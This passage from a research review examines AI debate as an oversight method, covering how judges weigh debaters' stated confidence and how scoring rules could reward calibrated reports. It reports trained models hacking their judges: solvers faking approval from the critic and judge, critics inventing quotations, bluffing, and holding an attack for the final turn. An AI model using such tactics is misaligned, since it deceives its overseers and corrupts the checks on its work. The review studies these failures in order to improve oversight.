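Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was large for mainstream judges, but for sceptical judges it was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

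Rahman and colleagues also scored the judges' confidence. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which judges heard only one side. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy and slightly worse than they did after a debate. If the debate judges had given the same answers with 70% confidence every time, they would have scored 0.21. They were still overconfident, mostly when they reported confidence above 80%.

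Judges who started out right were more likely to stay right when they heard both sides. When a consultant argued alone for the wrong answer, these judges ended with the right answer only 49% of the time. In debates, a debater as fluent as its opponent defended the right answer with citations, and 80% to 88% of the judges who started out right stayed right, depending on how sure they had been.

The researchers classified the debaters' methods of persuasion but did not compare debaters that sounded sure with debaters that hedged. The most common method was presenting conflicting evidence, which two AI raters both detected in about two thirds of cases. This may have protected the judges. The honest debater in the ship case can also present conflicting evidence, but the judge has no published paper to look up and must take the debater's word for what the records contain.

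GPT-4o judged these debates about as accurately as people did (69.8%). Its accuracy was 78.5% when the researchers told it to act as a person with a participant's background and beliefs, and told the debaters about that person. GPT-4o may have already known some of the answers, since all the claims came from published research.

### When both sides have the same amount of evidence

People did much worse in the detective debates that Liu and colleagues used to test rhetorical devices. As with the invented continents, the judges could learn what had happened only from the debaters. Rewriting one side's arguments with these devices moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards that side, but the devices did not include stated confidence.

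The judges' overall accuracy is more informative than the shift. The published percentages imply that only about 52% of judges picked the culprit from the two suspects. Among those who read a debate without any rewriting, the figure was about 51%.

The design of the debates probably explains part of this. Each side's argument followed the same sentence-by-sentence plan, declaring its suspect guilty, then giving incriminating facts, then explaining why they mattered. The two sides therefore sounded equally sure and gave similar amounts of detail, so the judges could not just pick the side with more to say. For the innocent suspect, the researchers had also chosen the one whom readers of the original mystery found most suspicious.

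A single detail could still help judges reach the right verdict. In a story about a stolen diamond necklace, the thief's pointed heels had left marks in the bedroom carpet. The innocent suspect, a colonel, wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence such as the heel marks, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. Many of the others had focused on the colonel's pockets and his opportunity to take the necklace. In this story, the judges could work out the answer from facts that neither side had made up.

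When asked afterwards which side had argued in a biased way, 30% of those who had read a rewritten debate answered correctly. They had sided with the biased debater less often than the other readers had (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). Suspicion of a debater's style apparently made them less likely to believe that debater without making their judgments more accurate. A judge who distrusts the 99% in the ship case could end up in the same position.

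The judges' confidence did not predict their accuracy either. Those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, unlike the confident judges in the science debates. Speaking order mattered far more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the actual culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second.

### Arguing for what one believes

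In all the experiments so far, the debaters argued for assigned answers. In 2025, Carro and colleagues asked whether believing its own case helps a debater. They used moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. These questions have no agreed answer, so neither the judge nor the debaters could check who was right.

The researchers first asked four models for their views and later had them debate one another before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they argued for the position they had given as their own, which seems to favor honesty. But when GPT-5 compared each model's arguments for and against that model's own view, it usually preferred those against. It judged them clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and examples.

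Sincere debaters may have won because the judge already agreed with them. When the models argued both sides of a question in turn, the judge chose the same position about 85% of the time on average, whoever was defending it. If the judge and the debaters learned similar views from similar training data, a model arguing for what it believed was often arguing for what the judge believed too. The experiment does not show whether sincerity itself also gave an advantage. An honest debater would not benefit from this agreement if the judge had no opinion about the ship.

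The quality ratings suggest that detail is not a reliable way to expose a falsehood. These models supplied more evidence and examples when they argued against their own views, perhaps because those arguments took more work.

The experiment also left out uncertainty, because the researchers needed to know what each model believed. They discarded every question on which any model changed its answer when they reworded it. This removed 155 of the original 300 questions, including many on which a model was presumably unsure. On the remaining 145, an honest debater would seldom have had reason to say "70%".

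When the models could choose which side to defend, they often abandoned their own view if the researchers described a judge who disagreed with it. They rarely did so without such a description. A model that expects the judge to prefer certainty might adapt to that preference too, although the experiment did not test this.

### Does falsehood give itself away?

On a hopeful reading, these experiments show that a judge can find the right answer without checking facts, because the side with the false answer has less to cite, leaves points unanswered or contradicts itself, and an attentive judge notices. The debates about invented continents provide the strongest evidence for this, and the science debates provide some.

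One objection is that the truthful side never had to admit it was unsure. In the science debates it could not concede, in the detective debates it began by declaring a suspect guilty, and in the sample debate about the blockade it spoke as firmly as its opponent. These results therefore don't show how the same judges would have treated a truthful debater that said it was 70% sure.

Both readings could be right, because they concern different questions. When the evidence points overwhelmingly one way, an honest debater can be sure, and its opponent has little evidence to cite. When a careful reader would be only 70% sure, there must be real evidence for the other side too. The dishonest debater can cite that evidence truthfully and in detail, and the honest one will probably mention it as well. The honest side then loses both its advantage in detail and its confident tone. The detective debates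 are the closest of the five to this situation, because both sides had similar material, and their judges did little better than chance.

The good results with the invented continents are therefore a poor guide to the ship case. They are an even poorer guide because the debaters there were not trained to win, and the one in the sample debate did not deny inconvenient facts. But the sceptic's argument is untested too. A debater that says "two records support me, one does not, and that is why I say 70%" gives the judge a reason for its doubt, and judges may find this more convincing than an unexplained 99%.

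### An experiment to separate the two readings

None of the five experiments could establish exactly how sure an honest debater ought to be. Researchers could calculate this in a test that used invented shipwrecks. For each ship, they would toss a coin to decide whether it had turned back. They would then write three records, such as a radio log, a harbour entry and a letter, each with an independent 70% chance of pointing to the truth. If two records indicate that the ship turned back and one indicates that it did not, two conflicting records cancel out and the third leaves a 70% probability that it turned back. If all three agree, the probability that they are right is 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%.

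Two models would read the records and debate before a judge who could not see the records. The researchers would then make several versions of each debate, changing only the sentences that state confidence. The table gives the judge's expected probability that the ship turned back when two of the three records indicate that it did. One column is for a judge who uses the arguments to work out what the records support, and the other is for a judge who averages the debaters' figures.

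| First debater: the ship turned back | Second debater: it did not | Judge who follows the arguments | Judge who averages the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% sure | 70% sure | 70% | 50% |
| 70% sure | 99% sure | 70% | 36% |
| 99% sure | 99% sure | 70% | 50% |

The difference between the first two rows measures how much the second debater gains by overclaiming. In the last row the first debater overclaims too, so comparing it with the second row shows how much the first debater loses by staying honest. If judges can detect falsehood from the arguments, their estimate should stay near 70% in all three rows. If they go by tone, it should be lower in the second row than in the first, or higher if they distrust the more confident debater. Another version could replace "70% sure" with "I'm not sure".

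Cases in which all three records agree would show whether the hopeful reading holds only where the evidence is one-sided. The researchers should also vary whether the second debater is allowed to misreport the records. If judges do well only when that debater must report them accurately, the success with the invented continents probably depended on both sides accepting the same facts. Some judges should see the two figures without arguments, to show what the arguments add. The researchers should tell other judges that the debaters earn a reward for winning, since the studies of advisers and witnesses left open how much knowing this protects people.

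The order of speaking would have to alternate because it strongly affected the detective debates. Researchers would also need about 530 judgments of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift in verdicts of 8.6 points, the size of the effect in those debates. Collecting that many is easy with AI judges and expensive with people, although asking for a probability instead of a verdict would reduce the number. The judges would be scored against the outcomes of the coin tosses. If the ship turned back in two of three records, a judge who says 70% gets an average Brier score of 0.21, and one whom the overclaim has pulled down to 36% gets 0.33.

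## How confidently AI debaters speak and what training does to it

In the shipwreck experiment, researchers would set how sure each debater sounds. In an ordinary debate, this depends on the models themselves, and training can change it. Models not trained to debate already overestimate their chances of winning. Training critics to win has taught them to bluff and to stop conceding, but it is less clear whether such training makes debaters express more confidence.

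### Bets on winning

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models from 2024 and early 2025 debate six policy motions from a schools debating championship. Each side gave an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech, writing each before seeing the opponent's speech for that round. After every speech, the model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory and explained the bet.

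In 60 debates between different models, the debaters' average bet that they would win rose from 72.9% after the opening to 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the final speech, even as they read the other side's arguments. Exactly one side wins each debate, so calibrated bets would average 50%. The debaters ended up 33 points too confident.

In 61.7% of these debates, both sides put their chances of winning above 75%. Prasad and Nguyen call this logically impossible, which is slightly too strong. Each debater bets before reading the opponent's latest speech, so both could occasionally have good reason to bet high. But calibrated bettors could do this in at most a third of debates. When both sides bet high, one wins and one loses, so it takes two more debates, each with a single high bet that wins, to bring the success rate of high bets up to 75%.

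In three further conditions, each model debated a copy of itself.

| Condition | Average bet after opening | Average bet after final speech | Debates with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies, told they are equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies, with each side's bets visible to the other | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

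Telling the models their exact chance of winning removed most of the overconfidence but not the upward drift. When prompted to think about why either side might win, the models raised their average bet by only 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, so part of the drift probably comes from focusing too much on their own case. People overrate their chances too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put theirs at 65% on average, though their estimates varied far more than the models' did.

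On average, the models did not bet more when their opponents could see the bets, as a debater trying to intimidate its opponent might. Prasad and Nguyen compared the bets with the models' private explanations, 40% to 50% of which contained a numerical estimate. Among those, the bet differed from the estimate 17.6% of the time when copies bet privately and 20.4% of the time when they bet publicly. Most of the mismatched bets were too high. Some models wrote that they were betting strategically, and Prasad and Nguyen take the higher public figure as a sign of this. But each condition had at most about 180 bets with an estimate to compare, so a gap of three points could easily be chance. Models betting in private also had nobody to bluff, so many of the mismatches may be inconsistency rather than strategy.

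### Expecting to win and believing the claim

The debaters bet on whether they would win, which is a different question from whether their claims were true. The experiment could not measure confidence in a fact, because the motions were about policy and had no agreed answer. In the ship case, the dishonest debater privately gives its claim a 30% chance of being true but tells the judge it is 99% sure. If it expects the judge to act like the readers of the accident reports, 64% of whom believed the confident witness, it should bet 64% on winning, and that bet would be well calibrated.

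The bets also don't measure how certain the speeches sounded. The models placed their bets separately from their speeches, and the opponent saw the bets only in the public condition. Prasad and Nguyen couldn't establish who deserved to win, either. Their AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

The results would matter for the honest debater if arguing for a claim also made a model more confident that the claim was true. A debater that began at 70% might then say 80% by its last turn without meaning to mislead anyone. Vamosi and Forkert's debates provide some evidence against this, because models that kept an answer after criticism stayed about as confident as before. The upward drift may therefore be specific to bets on winning. It may also be weaker or stronger in newer models, since the ten models Prasad and Nguyen tested are all old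 by the standards of late 2026.

### Training against a fixed judge

Prasad and Nguyen did not reward their models for winning, but debate training does. Arnesen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training models to win debates made the judge more accurate. But a model that trains for a long time against one judge can also learn to win by exploiting that judge's systematic errors rather than by being right, which is called judge hacking.

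Kenton and colleagues (2026) measured how debate affects judge hacking on mathematics problems. A solver answers a problem, a critic attacks the solution, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. The solver and the critic are the same model with different prompts, and training updates both roles but never the judge. The comparison condition has no critic. The researchers used the correct answers only to track how well the solver and the judge were doing, not for training.

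Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to use authoritative language, take unjustified shortcuts, and insert text that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. This impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The 2.1-point gain is small, but preventing the later decline in accuracy matters more, because developers who lack the correct answers would not know when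 to stop training.

One late solution from the condition without a critic is an example of this hacking. In the problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile, in order and one at a time, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. How many different typing orders are possible after lunch? The solver answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon. The correct answer is 704, since the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or the boss may deliver it partway through the afternoon. The solution included the remark "Confident. I'm right." and invented approval from the critic and the judge. The real judge accepted the solution. Kenton and colleagues present this as an example of overconfidence, but the faked approval may have persuaded the judge more than the confidence did.

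Adding a critic created a new way to hack the judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in a similar way.

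### Critics that stop conceding

The closest thing to evidence about stated confidence in this experiment is the change in the critic's behavior. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, and by the end it rarely did. Training produced the same nitpicking critic whether it was instructed to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against the solver. The critic's reward is its share of the judge's votes, so it gets almost no reward for admitting that a solution is correct.

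In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The judge then had to rely more on what the debaters told it, and the critic came to rely mostly on bluffs, which easily swayed the judge. The critic made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and wrote in capitals for emphasis. When the researchers gave the solver a turn to reply, it used capitals and accusations too, but the judge became more accurate and the solver was nearly as accurate as with the normal judge.

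A rebuttal can help here because the judge has the problem and the solution, so it can confirm that a quotation is false once the solver points this out. In the ship case, the judge can't check either the claim that a shipping record exists or the reply that it doesn't.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, found similar behavior in smaller models. They trained two copies of an open Qwen model on competition mathematics, again as a solver and a critic. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, often complaining that the solution was not a complete proof. In a longer version of the debate, the critic also learned to say first that the solution seemed correct, then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

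As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, quickly when it was a weak model (Llama 3.1 8B) and more slowly when it was as capable as the debaters. Yet the solver's accuracy kept rising. Being right improves a solver's chances even if it is likely to lose most debates, so the solver can get better while the critic becomes less honest. Wells and colleagues ran each version only once and call the results preliminary. They suggest having both sides make their final statements at the same time, or penalizing the critic heavily when the solver can show that an objection is spurious.

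Developers might avoid teaching a critic to bluff by not training it. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) approximated training by generating many outputs and selecting those that did best with the judge. Selecting only the solver's outputs worked about as well as selecting both the solver's and the critic's, and adding debate rounds reduced judge hacking. But in preliminary trials, Kenton and colleagues found that debates with an untrained critic did no better than having no critic, so they consider it essential to train both. The difference could come from the tasks or from using selection instead of training.

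### When the same reward favors honesty

Training to win can also make a model more honest. Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers and hide its mistakes. During training it learned to ignore this instruction and solve the problems correctly, reaching about the same accuracy as a solver with normal instructions. They think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. But when they told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors throughout training. The judge continued to believe them, so the critic had no incentive to stop.

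A critic that knows the truth may still struggle to convince a judge of it. When the researchers rewarded a critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this fairly well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent. An honest debater who accurately reports 70% confidence could face the same problem if the judge does not know how to weigh that number.

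### Which mistakes judges make

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied judging without any training. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic was free to agree or disagree with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Debate helped the judge in three of five pairs of models and made no detectable difference in the other two.

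The judges erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers. Where debate helped, it cut these errors by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with hearing only the solver. The researchers had Claude Opus label the reasoning behind a sample of verdicts. On the visual puzzles, in which a solver must infer a rule from examples, the judge had adopted the solver's rule and checked the answer against it in 89% to 100% of the wrong endorsements. On programming problems, the judges in the two pairs that debate did not help mostly treated repeating a debater's claims as checking them.

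Judges that rejected correct answers had usually put in more work, but they typically built a detailed and mistaken argument. One invented a bug that the program explicitly guarded against. Nobody compared Claude's labels with human ones, so the exact percentages are rough.

A critic could also make a judge check less. The judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues say it summarized the critic's objection as testimony instead of verifying it. In one debate, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge replied, incorrectly, that the program handled zero as a special case, and endorsed the program with 99% confidence.

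Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability. More ability would help less in the ship case, where the judge has only testimony.

Critics also made more mistakes when those mistakes were harder to expose. They wrongly objected to correct answers in 0.8% to 1.7% of debates about visual puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% of debates about programs. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of what a program does can look plausible to a judge that does not run it, whereas a false rule for a puzzle conflicts with the examples. These critics gained nothing from objecting to a correct answer, so many of the false objections were probably sincere. A critic rewarded for every rejection would also have a reason to make false objections deliberately.

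### Would training make debaters sound surer?

None of these experiments measured whether stated confidence grows during training. Prasad and Nguyen recorded confidence but did not train any debaters, while the groups led by Kenton and Wells trained debaters but gave only examples of their tone. The claim that training debaters to win makes them express more confidence is therefore a prediction.

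The main argument for it is that a reward based only on the verdict does not depend on what the debater believes, so any preference the judge has for confident speakers will shape what the debater learns. Even a moderate preference could have a large effect. Suppose a debater sounds sure in 10% of its debates and hedges in the rest, against an opponent that always sounds sure. Before a judge like the readers of the accident reports, it would win 50% of the time when it sounds sure and 36% when it hedges. If each round of training changes how common each style is in proportion to how often it wins, the odds of sounding sure grow by a factor of 1.39 per round. The debater would sound sure 75% of the time after ten rounds and 99% after twenty, though its evidence has not changed. If hedging lowered its win rate by only two percentage points, reaching 75% would take about 80 rounds.

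Human advisers who competed for customers drifted in this direction within eight rounds. Two findings from outside debate suggest that ordinary training on people's ratings can push models the same way. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Wen and co-authors, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, as showing that such training can reward convincing answers that are factually wrong. The most direct evidence is a 2025 finding by Leng and co-authors, which Prasad and Nguyen summarize as showing that training on human preferences pushes models to express high certainty even when they are wrong.

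Kalai and co-authors (2025) identify a related problem in tests that mark answers only as right or wrong. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn none, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Training on such marks therefore teaches a model to guess. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and "I don't know" would be better. Right-or-wrong marking, like a win-or-loss debate, also gives an answer the same mark whether the model states 70% or 99% confidence in it.

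The prediction may be wrong, at least in its simplest form. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, solvers without a critic developed hacking behaviors, including authoritative language, but solvers that faced a critic did not. An opponent may therefore restrain overclaiming when the judge can follow the dispute, though this is less likely when the judge can check nothing. The result also depends on which style the judge rewards. The 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested responded unfavorably to emotional language, so training a debater with them as judges might teach it to state falsehoods calmly, without ever saying "certainly". This change would show up in a count of admissions of doubt but not in a count of emphatic words.

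Researchers could test the prediction by saving copies of a debater at several points in training and giving each copy the same invented shipwreck records, which support a probability of exactly 70%. They would compare the probability each copy states in a debate with the one it gives when asked privately, with nothing to win. If the debate figure rose towards 99% while the private one stayed near 70%, training would have taught the debater to overclaim. If both rose together, the debater would be reporting its belief honestly, but training would have made that belief less accurate.

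## Scoring probabilities when some answers later become known

A developer who found that training had taught a debater to overclaim could penalize it for overclaiming whenever the correct answer later becomes known. This penalty can make honesty the debater's best policy, but only if it outweighs what the debater gains by impressing the judge, and only if the debater can't tell in advance which answers will become known.

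### Why the Brier score favors honesty

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if they expect a worse score from stating anything else.

The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose a debater believes a claim with probability p and states q. With probability p the claim is true and the penalty is (1 − q)². Otherwise the penalty is q². The expected penalty is therefore

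p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right depends only on what the debater believes. The second is the squared difference between the probability the debater believes and the one it states, which is zero for an honest report and positive for any other.

The honest debater in the ship case has an expected penalty of 0.210 if it says 70% and 0.294 if it says 99%. The difference of 0.084 is the square of the 0.29 exaggeration, so small exaggerations add very little to the penalty. A debater that believes 96% and says 100% adds only 0.0016 on average. The Brier score therefore offers little protection against the small, repeated overstatements that Barnes and Christiano worried about in long arguments.

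### When the debater also wants to win

Suppose a win is worth 1 and saying 99% instead of 70% raises the debater's chance of winning by 0.10. After the debates, someone finds the correct answers to a random 5% of the questions, and on those the developer subtracts w times the Brier score from the debater's reward. Researchers who study how to pay crowd workers call this spot-checking. They check only a few answers because an expert who can establish the truth may cost far more than several ordinary workers, as *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) points out.

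Overclaiming now gains 0.10 and loses 0.05 × w × 0.084, so giving an honest probability scores better than claiming 99% only if w is greater than 0.10/(0.05 × 0.084), or about 24. If someone settled only 1% of the questions, w would have to be greater than about 119.

The debater can also choose a number in between. If its chance of winning rises linearly with its stated confidence, the slope k is 0.10/0.29, or about 0.34. Overstating by d then gains kd and loses 0.05wd², so the best overstatement is k/(2 × 0.05 × w). When the weight w is 24, this is 14 percentage points.

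| Weight w | What a debater that believes 70% says | Penalty if the claim is settled and false, in wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 24 | 84% | 17 |
| 50 | 77% | 30 |
| 100 | 73% | 54 |
| 345 | 71% | 174 |

No finite weight on the penalty eliminates overclaiming, because a tiny exaggeration increases the expected reward in proportion to its size but increases the expected penalty only in proportion to its square. Large weights also make training noisy. For an honest debater that wins half its debates, the standard deviation of the penalty is about three times that of the win reward at a weight of 24 and about 40 times at 345, so the developer would need many more debates to train it.

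*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a straight line. A forecaster who receives a proper score but also wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1.

If every debater exaggerates by the same known amount, such as 14 percentage points, a judge can subtract it. This doesn't work for beliefs above 86%, because debaters would report them all as 100%. People may not make the correction at all, since Stanciu and Fiser's participants took an overconfident adviser's numbers at face value even after long experience with that adviser.

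*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) analyzes a related conflict of interest. A mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain and will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if the chance is high enough. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proves that, in general, a scoring rule that ignores this interest cannot prevent misreporting. Keeping the mayor's threshold secret reduces the temptation to misreport but does not remove it. The mayor can restore honesty by subtracting from the forecaster's pay whatever the forecaster gains from the decision.

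The developer sets the reward for winning a debate, so subtracting the debater's gain amounts to not rewarding wins. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies a scheme of this type for students who grade one another's essays. Sometimes a teaching assistant grades the same essay, and the student's reward depends on how well the two grades agree. Otherwise the student gets a fixed reward. With enough checks, careful and truthful grading is each student's best choice whatever the others do. The scheme worked well over three years in a large class.

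A debater on fixed pay would have no reason to overclaim about the ship. But it would also have no reason to look for flaws in its opponent's case, which is the purpose of a debate. Earlier training might also still lead it to try to win, and the developer could only estimate how strongly. Boutilier shows that when the error in this estimate is small, the debater's misreporting is limited. In the ship case, with a weight of 24 and 5% of questions settled, a debater that could still gain at most 0.01 by misreporting would exaggerate by at most 9 percentage points.

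### Paying two debaters

A developer could reward each debater according to its own Brier score. This rule is proper, but it gives neither debater a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Rewarding each debater with its opponent's Brier penalty minus its own makes them rivals again. Honest reporting still maximizes a debater's expected reward, because the probability it reports does not change its opponent's penalty. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, proposed similar rules that compare each forecaster with the average of the others.

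A third design gives the whole reward to the debater with the better score. Unlike the similar design that rewards the difference in scores, it is not proper. The table shows the honest debater's expected reward in the ship case under each design when its opponent gives a 1% chance that the ship turned back.

| Payment | If it says 70% | If it says 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Minus its own Brier score | −0.210 | −0.294 |
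| Its opponent's Brier score minus its own | 0.476 | 0.392 |
| 1 for the better score, 0 for the worse | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the debater wins whenever the ship turned back, whatever number above 1% it has stated, so overclaiming is free.

Overclaiming helps a side win under this rule when both sides lean the same way. In an example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event does not happen, and so expects a 20% chance of winning. By reporting 0.95 instead, the first forecaster would expect an 80% chance.

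The rule can even reward a forecaster who knows nothing. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) consider two forecasters predicting a single event, one who knows its true probability and one who knows nothing about it. Both claim certainty, but the uninformed forecaster picks a side at random. If the true probability is 70%, the uninformed forecaster wins 40% of the time.

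Monroe and colleagues prove that this problem persists even in contests with many events, where many people expected it to disappear because luck would average out. A forecaster who is behind benefits from exaggerating, for the same reason that a losing Go player takes risks, while one who is far ahead benefits from understating their confidence. Suppose a forecaster knows that the likelier outcome of each event has a 90% chance, and the rivals always say 50%. With 32 or more events, saying 70% is better than saying anything close to 90%, because it makes it less likely that a rival will win the contest. Two contestants will be roughly truthful if both have a real chance of winning and neither can predict the other's forecasts well.

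Contestants exploit these incentives. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no contest can be strictly truthful if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine who wins. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some false reports must do as well as the truth. They therefore pick the winner by lottery. With two debaters, each debater's chance of winning is one half, plus half the amount by which its Brier score is better than its opponent's. The honest debater in the ship case would win 73.8% of the time if it said 70%, and 69.6% of the time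 if it said 99%.

A contest that covers many independent events will almost always pick the most accurate forecaster if it holds one lottery per event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) describes another contest that finds a nearly best forecaster while keeping forecasters' reports close to their beliefs. Contest organizers need these methods because they have only one prize to give, whereas a developer can reward each debater with the difference in scores.

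Rewarding the difference is easier to exploit in debates than in forecasting contests. Witkowski and colleagues' forecasters all report at the same time, but debaters take turns, so one could mislead the other about the records, wait for it to state a worse number, and gain the difference. The developer could prevent some of this by having both debaters commit to their numbers before the first turn, although they then couldn't revise those numbers if they learned something from the debate.

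### Scoring reports against the verdict

If nobody ever finds the ship, a developer might compute the Brier score from the judge's verdict instead. The proof still works, but p is now the probability that the judge will say the ship turned back. A debater that expects the judge to say so 36% of the time, as the readers of the accident reports would suggest, does best by stating 36%, because its expected penalty is 0.230 for that number and 0.346 for its real belief of 70%. The scheme therefore trains debaters to forecast the judge, much as Prasad and Nguyen asked their models to do when they bet on winning.

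The debater can also influence the verdict it is forecasting. Its smallest expected penalty is v(1 − v), where v is the probability of one verdict, and this approaches zero as the verdict becomes certain. A debater could therefore lower its penalty by pushing the judge firmly towards either answer. Gao and colleagues describe a similar problem when students are paid only for agreeing with other students, which can reward coordination but not accuracy.

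Using an expert's opinion as the outcome is safer if the expert has evidence that the debaters can't influence. Even then, the expert's mistakes change which probability earns the best expected score. If the expert is right 90% of the time whichever answer is true, a debater that believes an answer is 70% likely to be correct should report 66%, because 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The developer can correct for these errors if their frequency is known, but if the expert has a consistent bias, debaters would learn to share it.

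### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Proper scoring already works for training single models on questions with known answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer a question and then state the probability that its answer was right. The model's reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of its stated probability.

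If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer with the highest p and stating q = p. If the reward did not include a point for a right answer, the model could get a perfect score by answering nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Under the logarithmic score, answering nonsense can still score higher even with that point included. A model with a 50% chance of being right would expect 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 if it stated 50%, but could get 0 by answering nonsense and stating 0%.

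Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model had to detect when evidence was missing. They sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
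|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only to be right gave wrong answers to 37% of the questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, as it would if it claimed near-certainty every time. Adding the Brier score removed most of the calibration error and barely changed accuracy. When the researchers instead told the model trained only to be right that it should analyze its uncertainty first, its calibration error fell only to 0.34.

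*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that calibration training made a model less confident in its wrong answers without making its reasoning less accurate. The model's internal activity suggested that it already had some information about its own reliability, and that training taught it to express this information. If so, an honest debater may have fairly good information about how strong its evidence is before any calibration training.

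But models' stated probabilities remain crude. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that they cluster on the same few values for right and wrong answers, even after training with Damani and colleagues' reward. It proposes measuring confidence by the relative probabilities that the model gives to two reserved symbols, which training can adjust more directly than a number in a sentence. A judge could use this measure instead of the debater's stated confidence. But if a developer also rewarded the debater for winning, it would have an incentive to inflate the measure.

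### Passing confidence between cooperating models

Several groups have had models share calibrated confidence while answering questions together. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) paired GPT-4o-mini with another model and corrected each model's stated confidence using questions with known answers. With Llama 3.1 70B as the partner, sharing confidence raised accuracy from 78.3% to 83.3% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and from 73.0% to 76.7% on difficult reasoning tasks. Llama alone scored 82.0% on MMLU, so most of the gain there came from keeping Llama's correct answers, which the pair had been losing when they didn't share confidence.

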